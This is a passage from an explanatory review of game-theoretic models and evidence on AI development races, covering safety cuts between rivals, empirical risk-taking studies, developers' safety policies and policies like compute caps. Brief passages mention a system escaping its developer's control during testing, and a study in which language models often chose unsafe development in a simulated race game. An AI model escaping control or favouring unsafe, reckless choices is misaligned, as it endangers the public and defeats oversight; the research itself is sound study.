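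Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds":

- Preemption: the only equilibrium is for both to race.
- Trust: mutual racing and mutual pausing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races.
- Safe Harmony: the only equilibrium is for both to pause.

For W = 1 and σ = 0.1, their formulas give these ranges for the cost of a catastrophe, C:

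| Leader's chance if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 60% | below 2.1 | 2.1 to 6.9 | never | above 6.9 |
| 80% | below 2.9 | never | 2.9 to 3.1 | above 3.1 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

Mutual racing is an equilibrium over the widest range of C when the two states are evenly matched, lasting until C reaches 8.9. If one of them pauses alone, its chance of winning drops from 50 to 18 percent, so only the risk of a very harmful catastrophe would justify pausing. A leader with a 90 percent chance of winning would still have a 67 percent chance if it paused alone, so it is more willing to pause.

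Roussel and colleagues describe Preemption as dominant near parity, but a modest gap can make a race harder to avoid. When C is 2, two evenly matched states could both pause if they trusted each other. At odds of 80:20 they could not, because the laggard would race if the leader paused, and the leader would rather race than let it catch up. At 90:10 the leader pauses even though the laggard races. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent and it has little to lose from a rival's defeat.

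How reassuring the leader's pause is depends on whose system can cause harm. If only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, the risk is 5 percent with the pause, compared with 15 percent when both race. But Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the laggard might finish its own system after losing. If it did so with the same safety level, the risk would be 15 percent, compared with 28 percent if both raced and both systems could fail independently.

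A pause by the leader is less risky in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where only the most advanced firm creates danger. Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up, and both may then hold back. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, because by waiting it would give up growth and its lead while the danger from its existing system continued.

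### How enmity can reverse the effect of a gap

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a highly hostile follower state may gamble on a risky technology, which endangers both sides whoever wins. If that follower is fairly capable, the danger falls when it catches up, because it then has a better chance of winning without the gamble.

A moderately hostile or weaker follower waits, and catching up gives it a reason to use the risky technology, so the danger rises. Enmity therefore affects whether a gap raises or lowers the danger, as well as how much danger there is. Two friendly developers might be safest when one is well ahead, while two hostile ones might be safer when level than when one is slightly behind.

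### Which rule fits which danger

Any developer's system can cause an ordinary accident, but a fault in a widely used system does more damage than the same fault in one with few customers. If harm is proportional to use, and the chances of winning in the worked example represent market shares, expected harm follows the winner-only column of the first table. The leader's caution then protects most users, and a gap between developers reduces expected harm. The least-safe rule fits better if one accident anywhere could be catastrophic and all developers' systems share the same hidden weakness. Polborn's example is the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, since the physics would have been the same for every country that built one.

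Deliberate misuse is closer to the least-safe rule. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so strict safeguards at the leading developer offer little protection if a follower's model is capable enough to help. A capability gap reduces this risk only while the follower's model is too weak to be useful to the attacker.

Loss of control is the hardest case, and modellers disagree about it. Roussel and colleagues count only the winner's safety, Gan counts every lab's, and Fudenberg and Koh count only that of the most advanced technology. The winner-only rule makes sense if the first developer to build a very powerful system could stop everyone else from building one, or if its success left them no reason to try. Otherwise, a losing developer could still build a system that escapes its control, perhaps during testing, before release.

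The size of the gap between developers affects when each one becomes dangerous. A leader far ahead reaches the dangerous level of capability first, and only its own safety matters until the follower reaches that level. The follower's safety then matters too, unless the leader has found a way to make such systems safe and the follower adopts it. A lead gives the leader time to be careful, but the follower's neglect can still cause a disaster later.

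## Evidence on who takes more risks, close rivals or those behind

In some of these models, a developer is most likely to cut safety when it is level with its rival, and in others when it has fallen behind. Researchers can't vary the gap between real AI companies, but they have studied how much risk students, skiers and racing drivers take against close and distant rivals.

### Cutting safety as a gamble

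Cutting safety work frees resources for capability, but it is also a gamble. A developer that skips a month of tests always saves that month, but occasionally the untested model fails and sets the developer back by far more than a month. Even if the gains and losses cancel out on average, a contestant may want the gamble, because only the winner gets the prize and losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little.

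In the earlier tournament with a lead of 2, doubling the standard deviation of luck raised the weaker side's chance of winning from 2 to 16 percent. An architect who is behind would prefer an experimental design that is no better on average but less predictable, while the leader would prefer a conventional contest. If the rivals are evenly matched, each still wins half the time when one chooses the experimental design.

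Risk also affects how hard people work, because effort matters less when luck matters more. According to Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, Hvide studied risk-taking between two equal contestants in 2002, and Kräkel and Sliwka extended the analysis to unequal ones in 2004. Two effects can then pull a stronger contestant in opposite directions:

- The likelihood effect: more risk threatens the favourite's advantage, so the favourite plays safe.
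- The effort effect: more risk makes effort less worthwhile for both sides, so both can save the cost of working hard. This gives even the favourite a reason to choose risk.

Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck (2008), in *Risk Taking in Winner-Take-All Competition*, tested these effects on 180 students in Cologne. In each pair, the favourite had the lower cost of effort and chose between low and high risk, which set how much luck affected the result. Both players then chose whether to work. If only one player worked, that player's chance of winning rose from 50 to 75 percent under low risk, but only to 62.5 percent under high risk. The prize was 100. The table shows the favourite's expected gain if both players respond to the risk as theory predicts.

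| Cost of working, favourite and underdog | Favourite's gain, low risk | Favourite's gain, high risk | What favourites chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 24 | 28 (both work) | 50 (neither works) | High risk more often, but not significantly |
| 8 and 60 | 67 (only the favourite works) | 54.5 (only the favourite works) | Low risk, significantly more often |
| 8 and 24 | 42 (both work) | 54.5 (only the favourite works) | Low risk about 70 percent of the time |

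The first row isolates the effort effect and the second the likelihood effect. In the third, a favourite should choose high risk because it would discourage the underdog from working, but most chose low risk. About half of those who did so expected the underdog to give up anyway, and low risk was the better choice given that belief. Favourites therefore protected their advantage more readily than the theory predicts.

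Only the favourite chose the risk in this experiment, so it couldn't show whether underdogs gamble. A later experiment, in Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck (2009), *Risk Taking and Investing in Electoral Competition*, let a challenger choose how risky a political programme to run on. Some weaker challengers did gamble, but the evidence that stronger ones played safe was clearer. Kräkel and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Nieken with equal rivals. Theory predicted that all of them would choose high risk to save effort, but only about half did.

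A leader may also gamble if it can copy the follower's gamble. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, show that whether the leader gambles depends on the size of its lead and on whether the risky options tend to succeed or fail together. If the follower takes a gamble whose standard deviation equals the lead, the leader wins 84 percent of the time by playing safe and 76 percent by taking a separate gamble of the same size. It wins every time by taking exactly the same gamble, because both results then change by the same amount. If two AI developers could skip the same test and would face the same hidden danger, the leader could protect its lead by skipping the test when the follower does.

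### Gambles that usually pay off

An experimental design is a gamble that is as likely to turn out better than expected as worse. Skipping a safety test is a different kind of gamble if it usually saves time and only rarely ends badly. In a model by Gürtler and colleagues, this second kind appeals to close rivals.

Each contestant's result is its starting position, plus its speed, minus its mistakes. Mistakes follow an exponential distribution, so small ones are common and large ones are rare. Working faster raises the average loss from mistakes by as much as it raises speed, so it adds risk without changing the average result.

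Let m₁ and m₂ be the average cost of the leader's and the follower's mistakes, and d the leader's starting advantage. The follower makes up m₂ − m₁ by hurrying more, so it wins only if the leader's mistakes exceed its own by more than D = d + m₁ − m₂. If D is not negative, the probability of that is

p₂ = m₁/(m₁ + m₂) · exp(−D/m₁).

The exponential term is the chance that the leader's mistakes cost more than D. The fraction is the chance that what is left over still exceeds the follower's mistakes. Suppose both averages start at 1 and one side raises its own by 10 percent while the other stays put. This is how its chance of winning changes:

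| Leader's advantage (d) | Follower takes 10% more risk | Leader takes 10% more risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.2 points | +2.2 points |
| 0.5 | +1.6 points | no change |
| 1 | +1.0 point | −0.9 points |
| 2 | +0.4 points | −1.0 point |

When rivals are level, hurrying helps either one because the loss from mistakes is below its average about 63 percent of the time, so a little more speed usually puts the faster side in front. If both hurry, the odds return to even and both make more mistakes. As the gap widens, the follower has less reason to hurry and the leader soon has a reason to slow down. Gürtler and colleagues prove the same pattern in equilibrium, as long as the drawbacks of hurrying are large enough and, for the leader, the gap is small.

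A follower is most tempted by larger shortcuts when it is slightly behind. If it doubled its risk, its chance of winning would rise by 10 percentage points at parity, 18 at a gap of 0.5, 15 at a gap of 1 and 6 at a gap of 2. A developer that could catch up with one big shortcut may therefore be more reckless than one that is already level.

Gürtler and colleagues tested their model on biathlon, in which athletes ski several laps and shoot at targets between laps. Skiing hard before a shooting round saves time but makes it harder to aim. They looked at the stretch just before the last shooting round in 130 World Cup races from 2016 to 2022. Athletes with one rival less than five seconds ahead skied about 0.2 standard deviations faster than those with none. A rival just behind had a much smaller effect.

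An athlete who skied one standard deviation faster missed about 6 percent more shots. The two estimates together imply that a rival just ahead leads to only about 1 percent more misses. Skiers near a rival may also go faster because they can shelter behind the rival or because seeing the rival motivates them. Gürtler and colleagues reply that the effect was stronger in the fourth lap than in the third, which shelter alone would not explain. But motivation could also grow towards the finish, so the evidence for a deliberate gamble is not conclusive.

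In earlier studies, fund managers who were behind bought riskier assets, and athletes who were behind switched to riskier tactics. These studies mostly compare people who are ahead with people who are behind, so they don't show whether someone slightly behind takes more risk than someone far behind.

### Crashes between close rivals

*Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) uses a more visible measure of danger, crashes in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Drivers crashed more often when there was more "crowding from below", meaning that more competitors were capable of passing them. The pressure came from behind, whereas in biathlon the rival ahead mattered most. A leader may therefore take risks too if its pursuers are close enough.

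In *Escalation of competition into conflict in competitive networks of Formula One drivers*, Piezunka, Lee and colleagues (2018) examined which pairs of drivers collided. They treated two drivers as similar in status if their records against the same opponents were similar. Such pairs were more likely to collide, especially if the drivers were close in age and performed well. The researchers argue that this happens because similar rivals disagree about which of them is superior, so neither gives way.

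Drivers of similar ability also spend more time near each other on the track, which would cause some extra collisions even if nobody drove more recklessly. Piezunka and colleagues report that this did not explain their result. Unlike a collision between two cars, an AI accident can involve a single developer. The reluctance to give way may still carry over to AI, for example when each developer waits for the other to slow down first.

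*Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style* (Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski, 2012) also found more accidents when more was at stake, in the playoff races that decide the NASCAR championship. In the races leading up to the playoffs, a driver's rank relative to the leader predicted accidents better than points did. If AI developers also care more about their rank than about how far behind they are, being second could matter more to them than being three months behind.

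Hostility can raise risk-taking without any change in the odds. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) compared American football teams' choices against traditional rivals and other opponents. On its last attempt to gain ground, a team can kick the ball away safely or gamble on keeping it. Teams took more risks against rivals, and so did people in a face-to-face laboratory contest. The study measured the relationship between opponents, not how evenly matched they were, so it is more relevant to the role of enmity in the AI models than to the role of parity. However, close rivals often become bitter ones, so researchers who measure only closeness could mistake the effect of hostility for the effect of closeness.

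Feedback about the winners can have a similar effect. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, ran tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 percent of participants did so in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when the experimenters stopped telling them what the winners had done, or reduced the number of contestants. AI developers see their rivals' successful releases but may never hear about the shortcuts that failed, which could make risk look more rewarding than it is.

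### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people choose between safe and unsafe development directly. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose at the same time:

- Safe development moved a player forward 1 step.
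- Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps and paid more in that round, whatever the rival did.

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers could not suffer a setback, as in the models where only the winner's safety matters. But a setback harmed only the winner, so nobody had to worry about a rival's recklessness.

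Level players had a strong incentive to edge ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always play Safe share the prize and earn 59 points each. If one of them instead chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize with a 10 percent risk of a setback, for an expected 99 points.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels. The experimenters later added the 10 percent group, which played Unsafe 64 percent of the time. That group came from a different mix of countries (69 percent were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group),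 so the lower risk may not be the only reason for the difference.

The findings about falling behind come from a search for other patterns in the data. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their opponents. In the fullest analysis, if a player had just played Safe and the opponent had played Unsafe, the player's odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high as if both had played Safe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

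The effect of race position is less clear. After a round in which both played Safe, each step behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. This result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out each player's first choice. It also depended on what had happened in the previous round. Adding up the published coefficients gives the change in the odds of playing Unsafe for each extra step ahead:

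| Previous round | Change in odds per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% |
| Only the opponent played Unsafe | −7% |
| Only the player played Unsafe | +19% |
| Both played Unsafe | +23% |

Players who were behind took more risks than those ahead mainly after a safe round. After playing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were more likely than those behind to play it again. This may be partly because people inclined to play Unsafe get ahead by doing so, which would hide some of the effect of falling behind.

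The evidence for copying has a similar problem, because two players in the same race may behave alike for other reasons. When Fernández Domingos and Han controlled for each pair's general tendency to play Unsafe, the estimated effect of the opponent's last choice fell by about half and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), so the paper's title overstates the evidence.

### Why the experiment doesn't test parity

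The experiment was not designed to test whether risk-taking peaks when rivals are level, and its analysis couldn't have detected such a peak. The regressions model the effect of position, after any given pair of choices, as a straight line from far behind to far ahead, which can't peak in the middle. If people took the most risk when level and equally little when one step ahead or behind, the line would be flat, and position would seem not to matter.

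The players were also equally capable. Gaps opened only because they made different choices, so a player two steps ahead had usually played Unsafe more often. A better test would give randomly chosen players head starts of different sizes and compare their choices in the first round, before their own behaviour could affect the gap. It could also make a setback harm both players, so they would have to weigh winning against a shared disaster.

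Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled how strategies spread through a population when people copy successful players. When selection for success is strong, the model predicts almost constant Unsafe play at the two lower risk levels and 2 percent at the highest. People's behaviour varied far less across risk levels. The model came close to the data only after the researchers added a lot of random behaviour, so it offers little independent support for their account of how people play.

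### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 percent and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent. People averaged 56 percent. Because the models varied so widely, no single one could stand in for human players.

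In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind. It played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when in front or tied for first, 30 percent in the middle and 33 percent when last. GPT-5.4-nano, another OpenAI model, played Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in every position. When Pham and colleagues told GPT-5-nano that its company's executive liked taking risks, it played Unsafe more often in front (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). They suspect this happened because risk-takers moved into the lead. Their comparison groups sole leaders with tied leaders, so it can't isolate the effect of being evenly matched either.

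It's also doubtful that such models follow the race well. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the game's rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do better, but their choices could still depend more on the wording of the instructions than on any calculation about rivals.

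### What AI developers' policies say about rivals

In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are competing for the lead, so they look more like close rivals than a leader with distant followers. The exact gap between them is harder to measure, because outsiders can compare only released models and their ranking may change with the task.

Two developers have stated in writing how a rival's actions might change their own safety standards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards OpenAI requires for dangerous capabilities, allows the company to relax those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

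The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back more capable models whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It promised instead to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

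OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's 2024 clause resemble the copying in the experiment, since both depend on a rival's lack of safeguards. A distant follower could not trigger either clause until its systems became dangerous enough. Anthropic's 2026 promise depends on the company's own position, and it fits models in which being ahead lets a developer be careful. But it would not require a delay whether Anthropic was level or behind, so it offers no guide to which position is more dangerous.

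None of these clauses shows that a close race caused a developer to become less careful. A company may keep a clause for years without using it, or cut its testing without changing its policy. Anthropic revised its policy while its models, its revenue and its understanding of the risks were all changing, and nobody can observe what it would have written if its rivals had been a year further behind. Companies also have a reason to blame competitors for decisions they wanted to make anyway. Cutting tests may even make the race closer, because a developer that does so releases sooner and catches up with its rivals.

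Better evidence would come from dated records of how long each developer tested each model and which planned tests it dropped. Researchers could then compare a developer's testing before and after a rival's surprise release, which narrows or widens the gap between them without any prior change in the developer's own safety work. But a surprise release also shows the developer what is possible and may raise the value it puts on winning, so the change in the gap might not be the only cause of a change in testing.

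## What levelling or widening the gap would do

Economists who design contests usually want more effort, so their advice is mostly about raising it. A government worried about haste in AI would want to reduce it. It could use the same tools in reverse, but some measures that look like restraints can make rivals push harder.

### Handicaps

A designer can even the odds by changing how much each side's effort counts. In the earlier raffle between architects who value the commission at 150 and 50, total effort is 37.5. If the jury counts every hour of the second architect's work three times, the odds go from 75:25 to even and the total rises to 50. Franke and colleagues show that no other weighting of two contestants produces more effort.

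Handicaps can raise total effort more in a decisive contest. In an all-pay auction with the same values, total effort is 33.3 without a handicap. According to Mealem and Nitzan's *Contest effort*, the best handicap raises it to 100, the average of the two values.

With three or more contestants, the rule that maximizes total effort evens the odds only partly. If a third architect who values the commission at 50 joins the contest, Franke and colleagues' formulas put total effort under the raffle rule at 42.9 without a handicap and 55.6 if the jury gives everyone an equal chance. Total effort peaks at 57.1, when the architect who values the commission most has about a 43% chance of winning and the other two have about 29% each. Each contestant works hardest when her chance is one half, but three people can't all have that chance, so the jury gives the best chance to the one who cares most.

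Someone who wants less effort would favour the stronger side instead. If the jury counted the first architect's work three times, the odds would be 90:10 and the two would spend only 18. A government that favoured the leading AI developer when awarding contracts would be doing something similar, while one that reserved contracts for smaller developers might speed up the race.

The designer can also level the prize by taxing it if the favourite wins and adding to it if the underdog wins. In *Equity and Effectiveness of Optimal Taxation in Contests under an All-Pay Auction*, Mealem and Nitzan (2012) find that effort is highest when the tax and subsidy make the prize worth the same to both rivals. With initial values of 200 and 100, this raises total effort from 75 to 150. In most Tullock contests, the best scheme narrows the gap without closing it. A windfall tax on the winner of an AI race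 could therefore increase effort if it fell only on the leader and paid for a larger prize for the follower. A tax that took half of the prize from whoever won and returned nothing would halve effort in both the raffle and the all-pay auction.

### Shutting out the favourite

A politician who wants lobbyists to spend as much as possible may do best to turn away the one who wants the favour most. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, call this the exclusion principle. Suppose three bidders in an all-pay auction value the prize at 200, 100 and 95. The third bids nothing, and the other two spend 75 on average. If the politician excludes the first, the remaining two are almost equal and spend

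(95/2)(1 + 95/100) = 92.6.

The exclusion principle depends on the rule that the highest bid always wins. In *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, Gale and Stegeman (1994) let the politician require the favourite to win by a set margin. The favourite then adds the margin to every bid, and the others bid as before. A margin of just under 100 would raise the total to almost 175, so the politician should keep the favourite in. In *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, Fang (2002) shows that the principle doesn't apply to a raffle either. The three bidders would spend a total of 78.4 in a raffle, but only 48.7 without the favourite.

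Sanctions that removed the leading AI developer could therefore intensify the race among the others, but only if a small advantage is nearly enough to win. Removing the runner-up would reduce effort in such a race only slightly if another developer were close behind it. In the all-pay example, the bidder who values the prize at 95 would take the runner-up's place, and total effort would fall only from 75 to 70.1.

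### Whether a compute cap could intensify a race

Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying* shows that a limit on what each side may spend can increase total spending. In an all-pay auction where the prize is worth 200 to one side and 100 to the other, the weaker side stays out half the time because the stronger side can always outbid it. If a law forbids bids above 45, the weaker side can bid 45 too and have an even chance of winning, for an expected gain of 5 after subtracting its bid. Both sides therefore bid 45 every time, and expected total spending rises from 75 to 90.

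The table shows total effort under other caps. The all-pay figures follow from Che and Gale's formulas.

| Cap on each side | All-pay auction, values 200 and 100 | All-pay auction, values 100 and 100 | Raffle, values 200 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 100 | 66.7 |
| 60 | 75 | 100 | 66.7 |
| 45 | 90 | 90 | 66.7 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 54.8 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With values of 200 and 100, a cap raises total effort only if it lies between 37.5 and 50. A cap never raises total effort between equal rivals, because there is no gap to close. Fang also shows that a cap doesn't raise total effort in a two-sided raffle. A cap of 30 makes the weaker side spend slightly more, 24.8 instead of 22.2, but the stronger side cuts back by much more.

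A low cap on bids can also draw in rivals who would otherwise stay out. Suppose three bidders value the prize at 200, 100 and 95, and bids are capped at 30. If all three bid 30, the third has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth 31.7, which is more than the bid. The total is then 90, instead of the 60 that two bidders would spend.

These results assume that nobody can exceed the cap. In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, a comment on the original paper, Kaplan and Wettstein suppose that bidders can exceed the cap at an extra cost, such as a fine, that is the same for both. Bids then fall, but each side's expected spending, fines included, stays the same. By the same result, if a tax doubled the price of compute in an all-pay race, developers would spend as much as before and get half as much computing.

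Che and Gale (2006) replied, again under the title *Caps on Political Lobbying*, that even a leaky cap raises total spending if it hurts the stronger side more. Their example is a lobbyist who is better at raising money than at other kinds of persuasion, and so loses more from a limit on donations. A leading AI developer might likewise depend more on huge training runs than a follower that relies on clever engineering. In their model, a leaky cap would then make the leader spend more to get the same results, and the follower would give up less often.

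So a compute cap could intensify an AI race, but only under fairly special conditions: the race must be decisive, the developers unequal, and the cap loose enough to leave a lot of room for spending. The danger is smaller when the leading developers are close, as they are in late 2026. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* (Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere, 2002) also finds that a lower cap always reduces the total spending one would expect before knowing how much each side wants the prize, even though it can increase spending in particular cases. A government that sets a long-lasting cap faces roughly the same uncertainty, because it can't know how far apart the developers will be in a few years.

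The larger worry may be that a cap that works would lead developers to take less care over safety. Two developers with the same compute can no longer get ahead by buying more, so they have more reason to try other ways, including shorter tests before release. A cap could therefore reduce capability spending while making the rivals more evenly matched, which is when some models predict the least care. It would be safer combined with rules on testing.

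### Publishing a method once and publishing everything

Openness about methods also brings rivals closer together, but its effect depends on whether it continues. In the earlier all-pay contest, one architect's old drawings gave her a head start of 30. If she publishes them and her rival can use them, the two become level and total effort rises from 70 to 100. Most of the increase comes from the architect, who works about twice as hard without her head start. A developer that publishes an important method once and then goes back to working in private may also have to work harder to stay ahead.

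Being evenly matched encourages effort only if a contestant can get ahead by working harder. Suppose the architects must pin every sketch to a shared wall each evening, and either may copy anything on it. An architect who works late improves both designs equally, so the extra work doesn't help her win. The contest then gives neither architect a reason to exert effort, even though they are evenly matched.

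### Gan's model of a shared frontier

Gan estimates how much continuous sharing might slow AI development. Three identical labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research. That choice determines the lab's arrival date, T, when its AI surpasses human scientists in every field. One lab wins a commercial prize, and the first lab's chance is

p₁ = exp(−κT₁) / [exp(−κT₁) + exp(−κT₂) + exp(−κT₃)].

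This is a logit contest. It uses the same formula as a tournament with Gumbel luck, but with arrival dates instead of design quality. Only differences between the dates matter. The parameter κ measures decisiveness, and Gan sets it at 0.075 per month. A lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other then wins 55 percent of the time.

Delay makes development safer in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan defines the value of a month as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe summed over the whole period. In the main calibration, this value is higher when labs are moving faster. Each lab therefore slows down until the value of a month falls to the lab's hurdle, the smallest benefit for which it would accept another month of delay.

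To find the hurdle, consider what a lab gains by arriving a month earlier. It gets its payoff sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate r. It also has a better chance of the prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of labs and π is the prize's share of everything they stand to gain. The cost is the extra danger, but the lab's speed makes only its own system more dangerous, and that system accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard. If V is the value of a month for the whole industry, the lab stops slowing down where

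V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which gives V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three labs, a discount rate r of 0.25 percent a month and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, no lab's odds would change and the labs would count all the danger. The hurdle would then equal r, 0.25 percent a month, which is about 33 times lower.

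Ideal open publication produces the same low hurdle without a rule. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from one shared frontier. No lab can get ahead, so the κ term disappears. A lab's research also brings everyone's arrival forward and makes everyone's system more dangerous in the same proportion, so the lab has to weigh the whole danger against the time saved. That leaves V = r, and the labs slow to the coordinated pace.

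| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or ideal publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

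A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt. Capability still advances because compute in the model doubles every six months and more capable systems speed up research. The labs accept such a long delay partly because the model leaves out the income they would earn from customers along the way.

Gan also takes the racing share of 50 percent as given and chooses κ to reproduce it. The calibration therefore gives the contest strength needed to make labs race that fast, but isn't evidence that the contest is that strong. The share of the extra danger attributed to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule. If labs first come to count all the danger their own research adds, removing the contest closes only 39 percent. These shares fall to 69 and 20 percent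 if full-speed development has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent.

Real openness would also fall short of the ideal. A lab that published late would keep a lead until then. At Gan's value of κ, a three-month lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 1.25, and a one-year lead by 2.5. Labs could also do their most valuable research in private, and nothing in the model prevents this. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, and people who wanted to misuse them.

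The labs in Gan's model are equally capable and have equal compute, so the model doesn't show what sharing methods would do to unequal developers. Methods are also only part of a lead. A developer with ten times as many chips could use a shared method on a much larger scale and still get ahead, which would restore some of the reward for effort.

### Why safety requirements can speed up research

A government could leave the gap alone and require every lab to spend more on safety. In Gan's model this helps, but labs offset part of the benefit by speeding up capability research. If all three must raise their safety share from 5 to 10 percent of compute, the share they put into capability research rises from 50 to 59 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 67.5 percent. At a safety share of 25 percent, they put all the remaining compute into capability research. Labs divert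 the extra compute from serving customers, and the model leaves out what those customers pay, so it may exaggerate the speed-up.

The labs speed up because, with better safety knowledge, delaying removes less danger. Gan isolates this effect by making safety research 25 percent more productive. If the labs kept their old pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise their research share to 61 percent, and the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the cases Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the improvement.

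The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also works through safety effort. In Gan's model, the Accord's controls and audits can lower the risk, but they don't change how much each lab gains from being first.

### Export controls, secrecy and support for a leader

Policies that widen the gap can hold the follower back or push the leader forward. In the earlier raffle example, doubling the follower's costs cut total research by a third, while halving the leader's costs raised it by a third. Someone who worries about speed itself should therefore prefer export controls to subsidies for the leader. Controls would matter more in a decisive race. If the rivals start level, doubling the follower's costs lowers total spending by 11 percent in the raffle but by half in an all-pay auction.

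But the follower may respond by taking more risks. In the earlier worked example, it cut its safety as the gap widened. This matters most if a failure at any developer could cause harm. A follower that can't buy chips may also develop its own or look for methods that need fewer of them, in which case the gap may not last.

The policy may also make losing more frightening. If a government openly seeks a decisive lead, its rival has more reason to think that defeat would be a disaster, which is what enmity measures. In the worked example's model, with decisiveness at 4, the winner's safety is 0.67 when the rivals are level and enmity is 0.75. If a policy opens a gap of 0.31 but raises enmity to 1, the winner's expected safety falls to 0.54. The gap alone would have improved safety, but the added enmity more than cancels the improvement.

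A large lead also concentrates power. The leader can be careful because nobody is close enough to overtake it, but for the same reason nobody may be able to stop it from misusing what it has built. The AI race models in this literature mostly cover accidents and who wins, so they treat a safe victory by a tyrant much like any other safe victory. A finding that a gap lowers the chance of disaster therefore doesn't account for the danger of misuse. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect established firms' profits.

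Secrecy about methods also widens the gap, or at least preserves it, because followers have to rediscover what the leader knows. Secrecy about capabilities is separate, since a developer could keep its methods secret while letting rivals or a regulator see how capable its unreleased models are. In some theoretical models, close rivals are more careful when they don't know how close they are, but each side chooses its safety level only once. If developers can watch and respond to one another, hidden progress makes it harder for them to hold back together.

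### Slowing everyone at once

A rule that limits every developer's speed equally leaves the gap between them roughly unchanged, whereas a cap that allows each the same amount of compute brings them closer together. For example, limiting research to the same share of each developer's compute would slow them all and let the leader keep its advantage. The leader might accept such a rule more readily than the followers would.

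In Gan's model, a common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months lowers the probability of catastrophe to 47 percent, compared with 57 percent if only one lab almost stops its capability research. The rule would need enforcement because each lab would gain by speeding up while the others obeyed. Competition law could be another obstacle, since rivals who agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Gan argues for treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not show that an exemption would be harmless.

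Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms would restrain themselves without a rule. Each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. As before, the only danger comes from the more capable firm getting ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

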